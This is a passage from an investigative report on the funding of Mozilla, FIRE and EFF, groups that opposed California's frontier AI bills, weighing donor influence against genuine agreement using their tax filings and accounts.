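Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Governor Newsom that it was "deeply concerned" about SB 1047. It thanked Wiener for improving the bill but feared that the Board of Frontier Models could leave the computing thresholds unchanged even as AI proved safe, which would hurt open-source developers. It also expected the bill to further concentrate control of AI among a few large companies.

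One of those companies, Google, provides most of Mozilla's income by paying to be Firefox's default search engine. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google in May 2025 that Firefox earned about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of that came from the Google deal. Together, those figures put Google's share of Mozilla's revenue at about 77%. Mozilla's latest audited accounts would show whether that share has changed since.

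Google gets search traffic in return for this money and can sell advertising against that traffic, which would be reason enough to pay even if Mozilla never wrote to a governor. A company's donation to a think tank, by contrast, buys only the think tank's work and perhaps some goodwill.

Mozilla's contract still makes it financially dependent on Google, because it would struggle to replace three-quarters of its revenue. It depends more on Google than R Street does on any funder on record. This dependence showed when Muhlheim warned the court against a proposal to ban such payments. The connection between Google's money and Mozilla's letter on SB 1047 is much weaker. Google also opposed the bill, but Mozilla argued that the bill would help companies like Google, and Mozilla had campaigned for open-source software for 25 years. Its interest in open-source AI explains the letter at least as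 well as Google's money does.

### Why "tech-funded" is the wrong total

"Tech-funded" could describe nearly every group in this section, but the payments differ widely, so the table separates them by kind. A dash means that no payment of that kind is on record, though one may exist.

| Group | Company gifts | Grants from foundations and the Koch network | Commercial contracts | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
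| R Street Institute | Google, amount and years unknown | $28.3m from 58 grantmakers, 2018–2025; Koch network at least $315,908 in 2024 | – | Individuals' gifts and the size of company gifts |
| TechFreedom | Google, amount and years unknown; a broadcasters' trade association, 2019 | Koch network: $40,000 in 2023, $280,000 in 2024 | – | Most amounts, and total income for 2024 |
| Engine | Google, undisclosed sums, about 2013 to 2018 | Koch network: $75,000 in 2024 | – | Everything else, including any Google money since 2018 |
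| Abundance Institute | – | Koch network: $5.7m in 2024, about 81% of income | – | About 19% of income |
| ICLE | Accepts them; no names or amounts | – | – | All amounts |
| Context Fund | – | – | – | Everything |
| Mozilla | – | – | Google search deal, about 77% of revenue | Not broken down |

A single percentage for technology funding would depend almost entirely on what the person calculating it counted as technology money. Hewlett and Packard made their fortunes in computers, so a critic could include their foundations' grants to R Street. The Hewlett Foundation alone would then make a quarter of R Street's recorded grants "tech-funded", although Hewlett made his fortune decades before frontier AI and at least some of the money paid for research on Congress. If the critic counted only gifts from technology companies, there would be no way to calculate R Street's percentage, because the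 amount Google gave isn't public.

The Abundance Institute's figure would change even more depending on whether Koch money counts as technology money. If it does, at least 81% of the institute's 2024 income came from the industry. If it doesn't, the share was between zero and 19%, and a critic who says that AI companies pay for the institute's work would need evidence about the source of that 19%.

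## FIRE: foundation grants and opposition to AI speech rules

Stand Together Trust's 2024 grant to the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) was slightly larger than its grant to the Abundance Institute, but it made up less than a fifth of FIRE's much larger income. FIRE has a long record on free speech, much of it unrelated to technology, so readers can compare its arguments about AI with its earlier ones.

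### From campus speech codes to AI

Alan Charles Kors and Harvey Silverglate founded FIRE in 1999, according to Ballotpedia's *Foundation for Individual Rights in Expression*. FIRE, then called the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, defended students and professors whose universities punished them for what they said. Its *Form 990* (2021) still described a mission limited to students and faculty. In 2022 the board changed "Education" to "Expression" and widened the mission to all Americans.

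FIRE's income more than doubled, from $16.1 million in the year to June 2021 to $37.1 million the year after, according to ProPublica's *Foundation For Individual Rights And Expression Inc*. Much of the new money went to publicity and advertising. FIRE's *Financial Statements* (2024) show that it spent $13.4 million on them in the year to June 2023, 39% of its total spending. Two years later it spent less than $1 million on them.

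A campus group would have had little reason to comment on state technology laws, so the donors who paid for FIRE's expansion beyond campuses helped create a group that argues about AI bills. They probably weren't thinking about AI at the time, since the board voted for the new name in March 2022, almost nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In the year to June 2025, FIRE raised $36.5 million, 74% of it from individuals and 26% from foundations, according to FIRE's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). Total income was $40.9 million in the report but $39.9 million in the audited accounts, because the accounts list about $1 million of unrealised investment gains separately. FIRE spent $29.6 million.

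FIRE also reports 10,409 members, meaning people who give $25 or more a year, but this figure is a poor guide to who funds it. If each member had given the minimum, the total would have been about $260,000, less than 1% of what FIRE raised. Individuals gave about $27 million, and FIRE received 22,594 donations from all types of donors, so the average individual donation was at least $1,000.

### The donors on record

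FIRE's *Annual Reports and Financial Disclosures* page links to its annual reports, audited accounts and tax returns, but not to a full list of donors. FIRE does name a few donors. In its latest annual report, for instance, it thanks the legal scholar Arthur Hellman for a gift that pays for summer legal fellows. Most of what outsiders know about the larger donors comes from the donors' own filings.

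InfluenceWatch cites three foundations' tax returns for its figures. The $5.8 million figure for 2022 comes less directly. *Can a Group Allied With the Right Defend the 1st Amendment*, a hostile Assigned Media article about FIRE's work on transgender issues, attributes it to the Center for Media and Democracy, a liberal watchdog. FIRE's financial year ends in June, so a gift made in a calendar year could fall in either of two financial years. The table gives a range where the two years produce different shares.

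| Donor | Amount and year | Share of FIRE's income | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand Together Trust | $6.1m, 2024 | 15–18% | The Trust's tax return |
| Koch network | $5.8m, 2022 | About 16% | Watchdog's figure, in Assigned Media |
| John Templeton Foundation | $2.5m, 2016 | 8% or 23%, depending on the accounting | Foundation's return, cited by InfluenceWatch |
| J. P. Humphreys Foundation | $1.15m, 2019 | 8–11% | Foundation's return, cited by InfluenceWatch |
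| Charles Koch Foundation | $1m, 2019 | 7–9% | Foundation's return, cited by InfluenceWatch |
| Bradley, Sarah Scaife, Adolph Coors and Diana Davis Spencer foundations | No amounts or years | Unknown | Watchdog's list, in Assigned Media |

The Templeton grant's share of FIRE's income depends on how the grant is counted, because it covered several years. *FIRE is supported by Templeton* (2019), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True by an admirer of FIRE who detests the foundation, dates the grant from January 2017 to December 2019. Spread over those three years, the grant was at most about 8% of FIRE's income. But FIRE records an unconditional pledge in full when the donor makes it. Counted that way, the grant was about 23% of income in the year to June 2017, a larger share than any Koch gift on record.

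The John Templeton Foundation began supporting FIRE long before anyone proposed a frontier AI bill. It offered FIRE a $100,000 matching grant for its campus work in 2004, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Foundation for Individual Rights in Education* (2004). The later grant also paid for campus work, a research and outreach project that the foundation describes on its website.

The Knight Foundation and Bloomberg Philanthropies may also have supported FIRE, and their tax returns should show any amounts. A gift from Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey would be more relevant to the charge of industry influence. The ledger of donations he publishes through #StartSmall doesn't list FIRE between September 2022 and December 2023, but he could have donated towards the group's expansion earlier in 2022.

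### Whether AI money could be hidden

No AI company or AI executive appears among FIRE's known donors, but those donors are mostly foundations, and FIRE gets three-quarters of its donations from individuals. An AI executive could have given FIRE several million dollars without anyone outside the group and the IRS knowing.

FIRE may not have to name its smaller donors even to the IRS. If it uses the 2% rule, its threshold for listing a donor on Schedule B was about $730,000 for the year to June 2025.

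FIRE's documents don't make clear how much it receives from companies. FIRE's *Financial Statements* (2025) list corporations among its contributors, but the annual report divides the year's donations entirely between individuals and foundations. Company gifts may have been too small to affect the report's percentages, or FIRE may have counted them under another heading.

FIRE also receives some money through intermediaries. Impala, a website that compiles grant data, lists the T. Rowe Price Program for Charitable Giving, which sponsors donor-advised funds, among FIRE's funders in 2025. It also lists the American Online Giving Foundation, which passes on donations from workplace giving programs. Neither listing is evidence that FIRE received AI money, but an AI company's staff could give to FIRE this way without the company's name appearing.

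FIRE's tax return for the year to June 2024 reports transactions with insiders, who include directors, senior staff, their relatives and businesses they control. Most transactions of this kind are routine. Schedule L of the return describes them and could show a link to an AI company.

### Whether FIRE needs the Koch money

FIRE could keep operating without its largest known donor. Its income exceeded its spending by $10.3 million in the year to June 2025, so it would still have had a surplus without the Trust's $6.1 million. Losing the same amount the year before would have left a deficit of less than $1 million. At the end of June 2025, FIRE had $53.5 million available to spend within a year, enough to cover about 22 months of spending.

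Losing every donor who shares the Koch network's politics would be harder for FIRE. The foundations on the watchdog's list are mostly conservative, and if they stopped giving at the same time as the Trust, FIRE might have to shrink. The size of the cuts would depend on how much those foundations give, which is unknown, and on how many of FIRE's individual donors have similar views.

FIRE's donors attach few visible conditions to their gifts. FIRE held $6.3 million of restricted money at the end of June 2025, and the only restriction on nearly all of it was when FIRE could spend it. The few specific purposes donors set, such as summer internships and a dataset on professors' political donations, are unrelated to AI. The accounts might not show a gift for AI work that FIRE received and spent within the same year, because FIRE records such gifts as unrestricted.

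Unrestricted gifts can still influence a group that wants the donor to give again. The Koch network has given to FIRE repeatedly, and FIRE's managers would notice if it stopped. But FIRE has a large surplus, so its managers have less reason to worry about losing the network's support than the Abundance Institute's managers do.

### The Kentucky testimony

FIRE set out its view of AI law most fully on 12 January 2026, when its legislative counsel, John Coleman, submitted written testimony to a committee of Kentucky's legislature. Coleman (2026) begins *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech* by claiming that AI is a tool for expression, like radio or the internet, and that people who "design, deploy, or use" AI systems to communicate, find information or create things therefore have the same constitutional protection as other speakers.

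Coleman then lists rules that this protection makes legally risky:

- limits on who may use an AI system or on what lawful things a general-purpose chatbot may tell them
- bans on using AI to create or distribute protected speech
- requirements that users prove their identity
- compulsory labels, watermarks or warnings on AI-generated content

He argues that courts have already blocked similar rules for social media. Three of the cases he cites are NetChoice lawsuits, so FIRE is relying on precedents that technology companies paid for. One of them, *Moody v. NetChoice*, is less decisive than he suggests. The Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that platforms' choices about what to show users can be protected speech, but sent the Florida and Texas laws back to the lower courts without deciding whether they were constitutional.

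Coleman's main AI precedent is *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a federal judge in California blocked a state law on election deepfakes, temporarily in 2024 and permanently in 2025. He acknowledges that the decision doesn't bind Kentucky. It also concerned political videos, which courts protect more strongly than almost any other speech, so it is a poor guide to how a judge would treat a safety report.

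Coleman recommends starting with existing laws on fraud, consumer protection, defamation and civil rights to address harmful uses of AI. These laws apply whatever tool a person used, and he expects them to survive constitutional challenges more easily than laws written for AI. If they leave gaps, he wants legislators to amend them narrowly. He also asked Kentucky to revise SB 4, a 2025 AI law, because its disclosure and assessment requirements risked compelling speech.

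The testimony doesn't mention frontier models or catastrophic risk. Its remedies include fraud and defamation laws, which punish people after they have harmed someone. Those laws would do little about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the kind of danger SB 53 requires developers to assess in advance.

SB 53 also differs from the rules on Coleman's list. It doesn't dictate what a chatbot says or require developers to label its output or identify its users. His objection to Kentucky's assessment requirements comes closest to applying, but he tied it to "expressive uses of AI tools", and a developer's plan for preventing the theft of a model has little to do with expression.

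AI companies could still use the argument that designing an AI system is protected speech. If courts accept it, developers would have a starting point for challenging safety rules as well as labelling rules. FIRE has supplied part of the constitutional case against frontier AI bills, even though it was on neither of the September 2025 lists for SB 53.

### The same arguments outside AI

FIRE objected to compelled disclosure before it had an AI policy. In 2021, when its mission still covered only students and faculty, it joined a brief against California's demand for charities' donor lists. It also uses the compelled-speech argument in disputes where technology companies have no stake. FIRE's latest annual report describes its opposition to a mandatory diversity pledge in the University of Connecticut medical school's version of the Hippocratic Oath. Assigned Media criticised FIRE for calling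 an Ohio school district's pronoun policy compelled speech.

FIRE takes a similar position on social media. In 2025 it lobbied against a Colorado bill that would have forced platforms to permanently ban users for certain violations. Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill and cited FIRE in his statement. The same year, FIRE opposed a Virginia bill that would have required disclaimers on altered or AI-generated images of candidates, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. FIRE's *John Coleman* lists "Same old playbook, new target: AI chatbots" among Coleman's recent articles.

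This consistency supports FIRE's claim to counterfactual independence, but its earlier campus work is stronger evidence. FIRE began working on social media laws after its 2022 expansion, when it was already receiving millions of dollars from the Koch network, so the agreement between its views on social media and AI can't show what it would have argued with different donors. FIRE showed the same suspicion of official speech rules in its campus work, which began in 1999, and its budget was still only $2.3 million in 2011.

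FIRE's campus record makes its objections to chatbot restrictions and political labels easy to predict, but it doesn't show whether FIRE would object to a rule requiring developers to report accidents. Someone could consistently oppose making students pledge a belief and still accept making companies report facts, as courts often do.

### The Cosmos grants

In May 2025 FIRE and the Cosmos Institute, a charity that promotes what it calls human flourishing through AI, launched a $1 million programme for open-source projects that help people seek the truth. FIRE (2025) announced that most awards would be between $1,000 and $10,000 and that winners would have 90 days to build a working prototype. The suggested projects included an AI system that finds weaknesses in a user's assumptions and an arena where models debate each other.

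The $1 million consisted of cash and computing credits. Prime Intellect, which runs a platform for open, decentralised AI development, supplied the credits. The announcement doesn't include their value or the source of the cash. FIRE's accounts show $261,944 in grants of all kinds for the year to June 2025, less than the year before and far below $1 million. But the programme was only six weeks old when that year ended, and Cosmos may have been paying for most of it.

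This is the clearest link between FIRE and an AI company, but it is a small one. The credits were for outside programmers, and nothing in the announcement indicates that Prime Intellect gave FIRE any money. The company gained publicity among programmers who might become customers, and it has an interest in laws that don't restrict open-source AI.

The programme's stated aims only partly suit AI companies. FIRE and Cosmos warned that "liability fears chill speech", an argument developers could use against laws that make them pay for harm. But they also warned that AI could become a "shadow censor" that hides dissenting views, a complaint about how companies might build their products.

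### Staff links

FIRE hired Ari Cohn as its lead counsel for technology policy in the year to June 2025. Cohn came from TechFreedom, which opposed SB 1047 and has received money from Google and the Koch network. His move connects FIRE to industry funding only indirectly. Few lawyers specialise in both the First Amendment and technology, and those who do are likely to move between groups that need them, such as TechFreedom and FIRE.

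Critics have less to object to in Coleman's career. He spent more than six years as counsel to the House Judiciary Committee, worked for two federal agencies and then advised the governor of South Dakota. None of those jobs was in the technology industry.

FIRE's directors are harder to assess because the annual report lists them without their employers. InfluenceWatch described several directors who served in 2022, including a Princeton politics professor and a former editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, but some current directors joined later.

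Technology is also a modest part of FIRE's work. Its whole legislative and policy programme, which also covers campus bills, cost $1.6 million in the year to June 2025, about 5% of FIRE's spending. FIRE (2025) reported spending $30,000 on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2025. The bills it listed concerned officials who pressure platforms to remove speech, children's use of social media, legal fees in civil rights cases and the law aimed at TikTok, but not frontier AI.

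### When FIRE and the companies disagree

OpenAI and Google's YouTube endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and faces. FIRE opposed it, and Coleman published an article calling it "a real threat to free expression". FIRE also opposed the law that threatened to ban TikTok, although Meta and Google would have gained users from a ban. Both positions follow from FIRE's general view of speech, and neither helped those companies.

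There are fewer examples of FIRE confronting a technology company directly, partly because the First Amendment restrains governments and not businesses. A group that enforces it in court usually ends up on the companies' side against a state. But FIRE does press private institutions in other fields. It defended a student journalist against Brown, a private university, by holding Brown to its own promises of free expression. It could hold a platform or a chatbot developer to such promises too.

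FIRE has been more willing to oppose politicians whose support the industry seeks. While OpenAI, Meta and Google were asking the Trump administration to block state AI laws, FIRE was defending the Iowa pollster Ann Selzer against a lawsuit by President Trump. It also filed briefs for Mahmoud Khalil and Rümeysa Öztürk, international students whom the administration tried to deport over pro-Palestinian speech. AI developers had no obvious stake in either dispute, so these cases are better evidence that FIRE is independent of the administration than of the developers.

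They are also relevant to questions about FIRE's conservative donors, some of whom presumably disliked seeing it oppose a Republican president. Assigned Media is more critical, noting that FIRE did not comment when the University of Oklahoma suspended a teaching assistant after a media campaign by Turning Point USA, a conservative student group whose event FIRE had once sponsored. FIRE takes on hundreds of campus cases a year and can't comment on everything, but it didn't answer the outlet's questions about how it chooses cases.

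## EFF: member donations and a refusal of Big Tech money

EFF publishes a more detailed breakdown of its income than FIRE does. It sorts individual gifts by size and separates money that companies chose to give from money that their employees or customers directed. EFF names few of its donors, but readers can use the breakdown to work out the most that the unnamed ones could have given.

### The accounts for 2023–24

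EFF wrote its letter on SB 1047 during the financial year that ended in June 2024. EFF's *Annual Report* for 2024 lists total income of $33,158,500 for that year. The last column of the table leaves out legacy gifts (money left in wills) and cy pres awards from class-action settlements, because both vary greatly from year to year.

| Source | Amount | Share of all income | Share without legacy gifts and cy pres |
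|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy gifts | $11,740,300 | 35.4% | – |
| Individual gifts over $50,000 | $952,400 | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| Individual gifts of $10,000–$50,000 | $827,500 | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Individual gifts of $1,000–$10,000 | $1,640,900 | 4.9% | 10.7% |
| Individual gifts under $1,000 | $4,028,200 | 12.1% | 26.2% |
| Individuals giving through foundations | $1,141,900 | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Foundation grants | $783,100 | 2.4% | 5.1% |
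| Cy pres awards | $6,051,900 | 18.3% | – |
| Corporate: employee- and customer-directed | $658,300 | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| Corporate: other | $235,800 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Investment income | $4,915,300 | 14.8% | 32.0% |
| Events, donated services and other | $182,900 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The first five rows add up to $19,189,300, so individuals provided 58% of EFF's income. Most of that came from wills, and much of it from a single one. EFF's audited accounts attribute 29% of the year's total to one bequest and 20% to one cy pres award, which was $5,725,500 from a case against the bank Wells Fargo. The award was 17% of all income but 20% of the $28.1 million that EFF received in donations, grants and awards, so the auditors probably used the smaller total, which would make the bequest worth about $8.2 million.

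EFF has more than 30,000 members. Its audited figure for membership income matches the row for gifts under $1,000 and works out to about $130 a member. EFF says on an undated fundraising page that about 60% of the previous year's revenue came from individuals, and a quarter of all revenue came from people who gave less than $1,000. The 60% figure fits 2023–24, but a quarter is twice the share from gifts under $1,000 in that year's accounts, so the page probably describes a different year.

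Without legacy gifts and cy pres awards, EFF would have taken in $15.4 million, $6.5 million less than it spent. It therefore relies on these windfalls, but their sources had little power over its position on SB 1047. The donor of the large bequest was dead, and Wells Fargo paid because it was sued. Living supporters can change their wills, but EFF may never find out if they do.

### How much came from companies

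Companies provided $894,100. Of that, $658,300 came from corporate matches of employees' donations, awards to charities that employee groups choose, and portions of purchases that customers assign to charity. EFF's annual report seems to have swapped two footnotes, since the one explaining these payments is attached to foundation grants and the one about grants is attached to employee gifts.

Employees choose where matched gifts go, though a company could remove EFF from its matching scheme. Companies themselves decided to give the remaining $235,800.

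The share these sums represent depends on the total used as the denominator.

| Denominator | Total | All corporate money | Company-decided money |
|---|---|---|---|
| All income in the annual report | $33.2m | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Income on the tax return | $29.4m | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Donations, grants and awards only | $28.1m | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| All income except legacy gifts and cy pres | $15.4m | 5.8% | 1.5% |
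| The same, also without investment income | $10.5m | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The tax return gives a lower total than the annual report because it leaves out $3.7 million of gains on investments that EFF hadn't sold.

The 2.7% figure is the right one for where EFF's money came from that year, but 5.8% is a better measure of how much EFF relies on companies, because EFF can't count on another $8 million bequest. A critic could cite only the last row and a defender only the first, and both figures would be correct despite differing by a factor of three. Even in the last row, companies' own gifts are a small part of EFF's income.

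EFF could also have managed without corporate contributions. At the end of June 2024, it had $26.3 million available to spend within a year, 29 times what corporations contributed that year.

EFF's 2023–24 accounts understate the importance of foundations more than that of companies. Like FIRE, EFF records the full amount of a grant when a foundation promises it. Promised but unpaid grants fell from $3.7 million to $174,000 during the year, so EFF collected roughly $3.6 million more in grant money than it recorded in new grants.

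### The year to June 2025

EFF's total income fell to $21.6 million the following year, according to its tax return (EFF, 2026). Cy pres awards dropped from $6.1 million to $474,244. Members gave only about $222,000 more than the year before, but their share of reported income rose from 14% to 20%.

EFF's Form 990 doesn't list company gifts separately. It includes them in a $15.2 million line that also covers foundations and larger individual donors, so the corporate share can't be calculated from the form. If companies had given the same amount as the year before, their share would have risen from 3.0% to 4.1% only because EFF's total income fell.

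EFF's audited accounts for 2024–25 may not separate foundation grants from corporate grants either, since the previous year's accounts combined them on one line. The best place to look for the newer breakdown is the financial report in EFF's annual report.

The return does help show whether EFF has a very large donor that it doesn't name. Charities have to show that they get enough support from the public, so EFF reported its income over five years, $110.1 million. It also reported that the amounts individual donors gave beyond 2% of that total, or about $2.2 million each, added up to $12.3 million. The large bequest in 2023–24 and another that provided 23% of the previous year's total probably account for most of this excess.

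That leaves little room for a hidden donor on the scale of Stand Together Trust, which gave FIRE $6.1 million in one year. But the test's 2% limit doesn't apply to gifts from other publicly supported charities, which can include sponsors of donor-advised funds. A donor who gave through such a fund might not show up in the excess.

EFF also spent $4.2 million more than it took in that year. Its wage bill had grown after negotiations with its staff union. Deficits like that would eventually make a new large donor more tempting, although EFF still had net assets of $56.1 million, including its building.

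### EFF's rules for donors

In an undated post addressed to companies, EFF says it "won't take money from Google, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, or Tesla". It also promises that it won't endorse products and won't change its mission or message to please a donor of any size.

A more general donor policy, last updated in May 2022, says that donors "do not set or influence our agenda or our positions". EFF encourages them to give to its general funds and doesn't expect programme staff to raise money for their own projects or salaries. This matters for the independence of EFF's decisions, because a lawyer who has to raise her own salary has a personal reason to keep a donor happy.

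EFF's *Corporate Giving and Sponsorships* offers companies that donate public thanks, merchandise, discounted memberships for employees, invitations to members' events and talks by EFF staff, but no say in policy.

EFF's promise that donors don't influence its positions is easier to believe than its promise that they don't influence its agenda. EFF lets some donors earmark money, provided they don't tell it how to do the work. One earmarked fund pays for a "chair to eliminate stupid patents". A donor who funds that post affects how much of EFF's time goes to patents, even if EFF already opposed weak patents. None of the earmarked funds named in the 2023–24 accounts concerns AI legislation.

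EFF also keeps donors' identities confidential, including those of donors it turns down, so outsiders can't tell whether Google or Meta has offered money since EFF announced its refusal.

The executive director works with the fundraising team and makes the final decision on each gift. EFF's *Press Releases* (2025) announced that Cindy Cohn, executive director for a decade, would step down by mid-2026. Much of the policy depends on the director's judgment, so a new director could apply the same policy differently.

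EFF's board has some formal protection against conflicts of interest. Its tax return lists thirteen of the fourteen voting members as independent. Under EFF's policy, directors and staff must make their best efforts to disclose a financial interest in any matter under discussion, and they may withdraw from the meeting but don't have to.

### Gaps in the refusal

EFF refuses money from six companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all have frontier models. The list leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose entire business depends on such models. It also leaves out Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though it includes Musk's Tesla.

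EFF decides case by case whether to accept a company's money, so it may still refuse a company that isn't on the list. None of these companies appears among the supporters EFF thanks by name. But its promise about Big Tech doesn't establish whether it takes money from AI developers.

EFF also invites companies in its post to match their employees' donations, but doesn't say whether its refusal covers matching payments from Google or Microsoft. The accounts don't list the companies behind the $658,300 in employee- and customer-directed money, so some of it could have come from the six. Even if all of it did, it would be 2% of EFF's income for the year.

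#### Donated shares

EFF accepts shares from founders, investors and early employees of startups, including companies that aren't yet public. An AI founder could therefore give EFF shares in their company, and the gift would probably count as an individual donation. In the year to June 2025, EFF received 40 gifts of securities worth $655,888 and 137 gifts of cryptocurrency worth $191,590. The tax return doesn't list the donors or the companies whose shares they gave.

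EFF tries to sell donated assets within three business days of the first reasonable opportunity to sell them on a public exchange, so that it has no stake in a company's success. This works for listed shares, but shares in private companies don't trade on a public exchange. EFF's audited accounts include $49,998 of privately held stock in both June 2023 and June 2024.

The donated shares were valued at about 0.1% of EFF's investments, but that valuation comes from the share certificate the donor supplied, and startup shares can become worth far more. EFF could remove the doubt by naming the company.

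#### Large individual donors

Techrights (2020), a website that campaigns against software patents, complained that EFF asks members for money while holding more than $40 million and not naming its big sponsors. Though EFF now thanks some foundations and companies by name, the complaint is still partly fair, because EFF doesn't publish how much each of them gave or identify its large individual donors.

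The breakdown of donations by size makes this less worrying than it would be for FIRE. In 2023–24, living individuals who gave more than $50,000 provided $952,400 in total, and those who gave that much through foundations provided another $789,300. Together, these donations made up 5.3% of EFF's income.

If all of that had come from AI executives, and all corporate money from AI companies, the total would have been $2.6 million, or 7.9% of all income (17% if legacy gifts and cy pres awards are excluded). This is an upper limit, not an estimate, because there is no evidence that any of the money came from AI developers. An AI executive could also have given less than $50,000, but each such gift would have been under 0.2% of EFF's income.

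### The companies and foundations EFF names

EFF's 2024 annual report thanks four companies:

- Fastly, which speeds up the delivery of websites
- DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google
- Corellium, which makes virtual phones for security testing and spent years fighting a lawsuit by Apple
- No Starch Press, a publisher of technical books

EFF's *2025 Annual Report* thanks the same four. A July 2026 list in EFF's corporate giving brochure names 17 other organisations, including the VPN services Windscribe and X-VPN and the web analytics company Matomo. None of the 21 is a major developer of frontier models.

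Some of these companies gain when EFF succeeds. People who worry about online tracking are more likely to use DuckDuckGo or pay for a VPN, and EFF tells companies in its post that "Digital rights are good for business!" EFF refuses money from the largest companies but can still take it from their competitors. But a VPN service had little reason to care about a bill on frontier models.

The 2026 list also includes two law firms, Wilson Sonsini and Keker, Van Nest & Peters. Keker defended Google against Oracle and has represented OpenAI in copyright cases. Law firms give their own money, not their clients', and often support nonprofits whose cases interest their lawyers. Still, Keker's gift is the closest link to a frontier developer among EFF's named corporate supporters.

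#### Foundations

EFF thanks six foundations in its 2024 report, and three of them have money from technology. The founder of the classified-ads site Craigslist set up Craig Newmark Philanthropies, and Shel Kaphan, Amazon's first employee, set up the Kaphan Foundation. The Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web supports technologies related to Filecoin, a cryptocurrency network that pays people to store files. The other three are the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, whose money came from cars and finance.

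EFF's 2025 report no longer thanks Open Society or Newmark. Their grants may simply have ended.

The Filecoin foundation is EFF's largest known technology-linked funder, but its grants don't appear in EFF's corporate line. Grantable lists two grants from the foundation in 2023 and 2024 totalling $4.0 million, out of $9.7 million that EFF received from 111 funders between 2023 and 2025. If the $4.0 million were split evenly, it would be $2 million a year, more than twice what all companies gave EFF in 2023–24.

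The two organisations are also close. LittleSis, a crowd-sourced database of connections between powerful people and organisations, lists the foundation's president, Marta Belcher, as counsel to EFF.

EFF has done work that suits this funder. In February 2024 it gave legal help to Mike Damm, a computer scientist who runs a free gateway to the Interplanetary File System (IPFS), a way of storing files across many computers. A software company claimed that he could be liable because its lawyers had used the gateway to find software keys. The foundation had an interest in the outcome because the company that created Filecoin also created IPFS. EFF has long argued that people who run internet infrastructure shouldn't be liable for what strangers do with it, so a plausible explanation is that the foundation chose to fund a group that already agreed with it.

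That principle also resembles an objection to SB 1047, that developers shouldn't be held responsible for other people's misuse of their models. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, and Filecoin's business doesn't depend on training frontier models.

Other foundation grants had little to do with bills like SB 1047. In November 2024, the Ford Foundation approved $900,333 for EFF's work in 2025 and 2026 on surveillance, discrimination, broadband access and global technology governance. If EFF recorded the whole grant in the year to June 2025, it was 4.2% of that year's income. The MacArthur Foundation gave $600,000 in 2013 and $900,000 in 2016, each over three years. In 2020 it gave another $26,000 for a workshop partly about how lawsuits could make California's public agencies more open about the AI systems they buy.

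#### The Open Philanthropy grant

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, distributes money mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) records a $199,000 grant to EFF in November 2016 for preliminary work on AI policy led by Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at EFF. The website of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, lists a grant with the same date, amount and purpose under the title *Electronic Frontier Foundation — AI Scenarios and Social Impacts*. Both entries refer to the same payment.

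The money came originally from Facebook, but calling it Facebook money for AI policy would be misleading about its purpose. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", the concern behind SB 1047, so any influence on EFF should have made it friendlier to the bill. Instead, EFF complained in its 2024 letter that the focus on future catastrophes drew attention away from present harms. The grant was also more than seven years old by then, and Eckersley had died in 2022.

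### Money from Google and Facebook cases

EFF's current policy is to refuse Big Tech money, but critics also point to money it received in the past, especially from settlements of privacy lawsuits against Google and Facebook. EFF received $100,000 from the settlement of the Beacon case against Facebook, for example. The court's order and EFF's accounts from the same period are the records to check for its share of the Google Buzz settlement.

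More recent awards came from other industries. Besides the Wells Fargo money, EFF's awards in 2023–24 came from cases involving the restaurant chain Cheesecake Factory, the online-shop software maker Volusion, and a data breach at the health insurer Anthem. Over the five years to June 2025, EFF received $8.8 million in cy pres awards, about 8% of its income. More than two-thirds of the award money arrived in 2023–24. The tax return doesn't name the cases behind the other years' awards.

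EFF's policies leave open whether its refusal of Big Tech money covers settlements. If a court gave EFF part of a settlement with Google, EFF could accept the money on the grounds that it wasn't a donation, though a critic could reply that it still came from Google.

#### Google's disclosure in Oracle v. Google

Oracle sued Google in 2010 for copying parts of the Java programming language into Android, its phone software. In August 2012 the judge, William Alsup, ordered both companies to identify commenters on the case who had received money from them. Critics cite Google's response as evidence that Google had funded EFF. EFF and Google both argued that copyright shouldn't cover the interfaces programs use to communicate.

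How much Google's disclosed payment shows depends on its type and timing. A voluntary gift would be stronger evidence of a relationship than a settlement award, and a gift made during Oracle's lawsuit would be stronger evidence of influence on EFF's view of the case than one made before it. Readers can compare Google's filing, which is on the court's docket, with the reports or statements that EFF's *Annual Reports and Financial Information* lists for each financial year from 2008–09 to 2014–15.

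#### The criticism and EFF's answers

In a separate post, Techrights said that EFF had taken money from Google and should give it back. The site, which mostly agrees with EFF about patents, argued that the money made EFF look less committed to privacy and let opponents of patent reform claim that reformers were working for Google. The post doesn't specify the amount or whether the money was a gift or a settlement award. If it was an award, returning it would benefit the company that users had sued.

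EFF's published answers are general, pointing to its variety of funders, its rule against donor influence and its refusal of money from the six companies. In its post for companies, EFF adds that "if EFF was Big Tech astroturf, we'd drive nicer cars". Neither that post nor the donor policy discusses the Google and Facebook settlements or the Oracle case.

EFF's record is better evidence of its independence from Big Tech than its policies are, though the record is mixed. In 2024 Amazon's Ring stopped letting police use its app to request footage from camera owners, after EFF had campaigned against the company for almost five years. EFF's browser extension, Privacy Badger, began opting users out of Google's "Privacy Sandbox" advertising system by default. But EFF also celebrated the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on platforms' speech rights in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case in which it had filed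 a brief, and that ruling pleased the companies whose money EFF refuses.

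## Telling influence from agreement

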